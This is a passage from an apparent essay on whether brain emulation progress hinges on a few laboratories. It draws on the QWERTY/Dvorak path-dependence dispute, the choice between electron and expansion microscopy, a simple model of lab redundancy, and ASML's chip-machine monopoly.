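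Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy tests badly controlled and noted that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who received extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a large, known improvement rarely goes unused for long, because somebody can make money by helping people switch.

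Their reply weakens the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't show that history had no effect. If the layouts are equally good, accidents decided where the letters are without changing how fast people type. Accidents could similarly decide whether laboratories map brains with electron or light microscopes without changing the year emulation arrives, unless one method leads there sooner. Light microscopy of expanded tissue may do so, since the tissue keeps its protein labels.

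There is some risk that brain mappers will get stuck with electron microscopy. PATHFINDER was trained on electron microscope images, so a laboratory that chooses expansion microscopy gives up some of its benefit for now. But several groups took up expansion microscopy after 2015, despite decades of investment in electron microscopes. The argument that the chance of profit leads people to switch to a better technology is weaker here than for keyboards, because few customers are waiting to buy a brain map. A grant committee can also stay with a familiar method simply because nobody yet knows whether the alternative works.

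### Applying these studies to emulation

The studies suggest that the large inputs emulation takes from other fields depend less on particular people than emulation's own methods do. Thousands of engineers at many companies helped make computing cheap, while expansion microscopy and protein barcodes each began with a small team in a field of fewer than 500 people.

Suppose each laboratory would take 20 years on average to solve a problem, with the same chance of success each day. With 50 laboratories working independently, the first solution takes about five months on average, and losing one laboratory delays it by about three days. With two laboratories, the average wait is ten years, and losing one adds another ten.

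This reasoning is weaker than the numbers make it look. Almost every invention seems in hindsight to have come from a few people, because history records who succeeded and not who else could have. Judged this way, deep learning would also seem to have depended on one team, the one that won the 2012 image contest. Far more laboratories might have thought of swelling tissue in a gel than were trying to emulate brains, since anyone who worked with gels and microscopes could have had the idea. The newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study also came from outside the field, so a field with two laboratories may have more than two possible inventors.

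Even an industry with many contributors can depend on one of them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it took decades to develop them. If that effort had failed, thousands of engineers elsewhere could not have replaced it quickly. Companies also copy each other's plans, so 50 laboratories may make far fewer than 50 independent attempts.

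The small number of people working on brain emulation would matter less if AGI arrived while important methods were still missing. Losing a laboratory in the 2020s would then delay its method only until AI systems found it.
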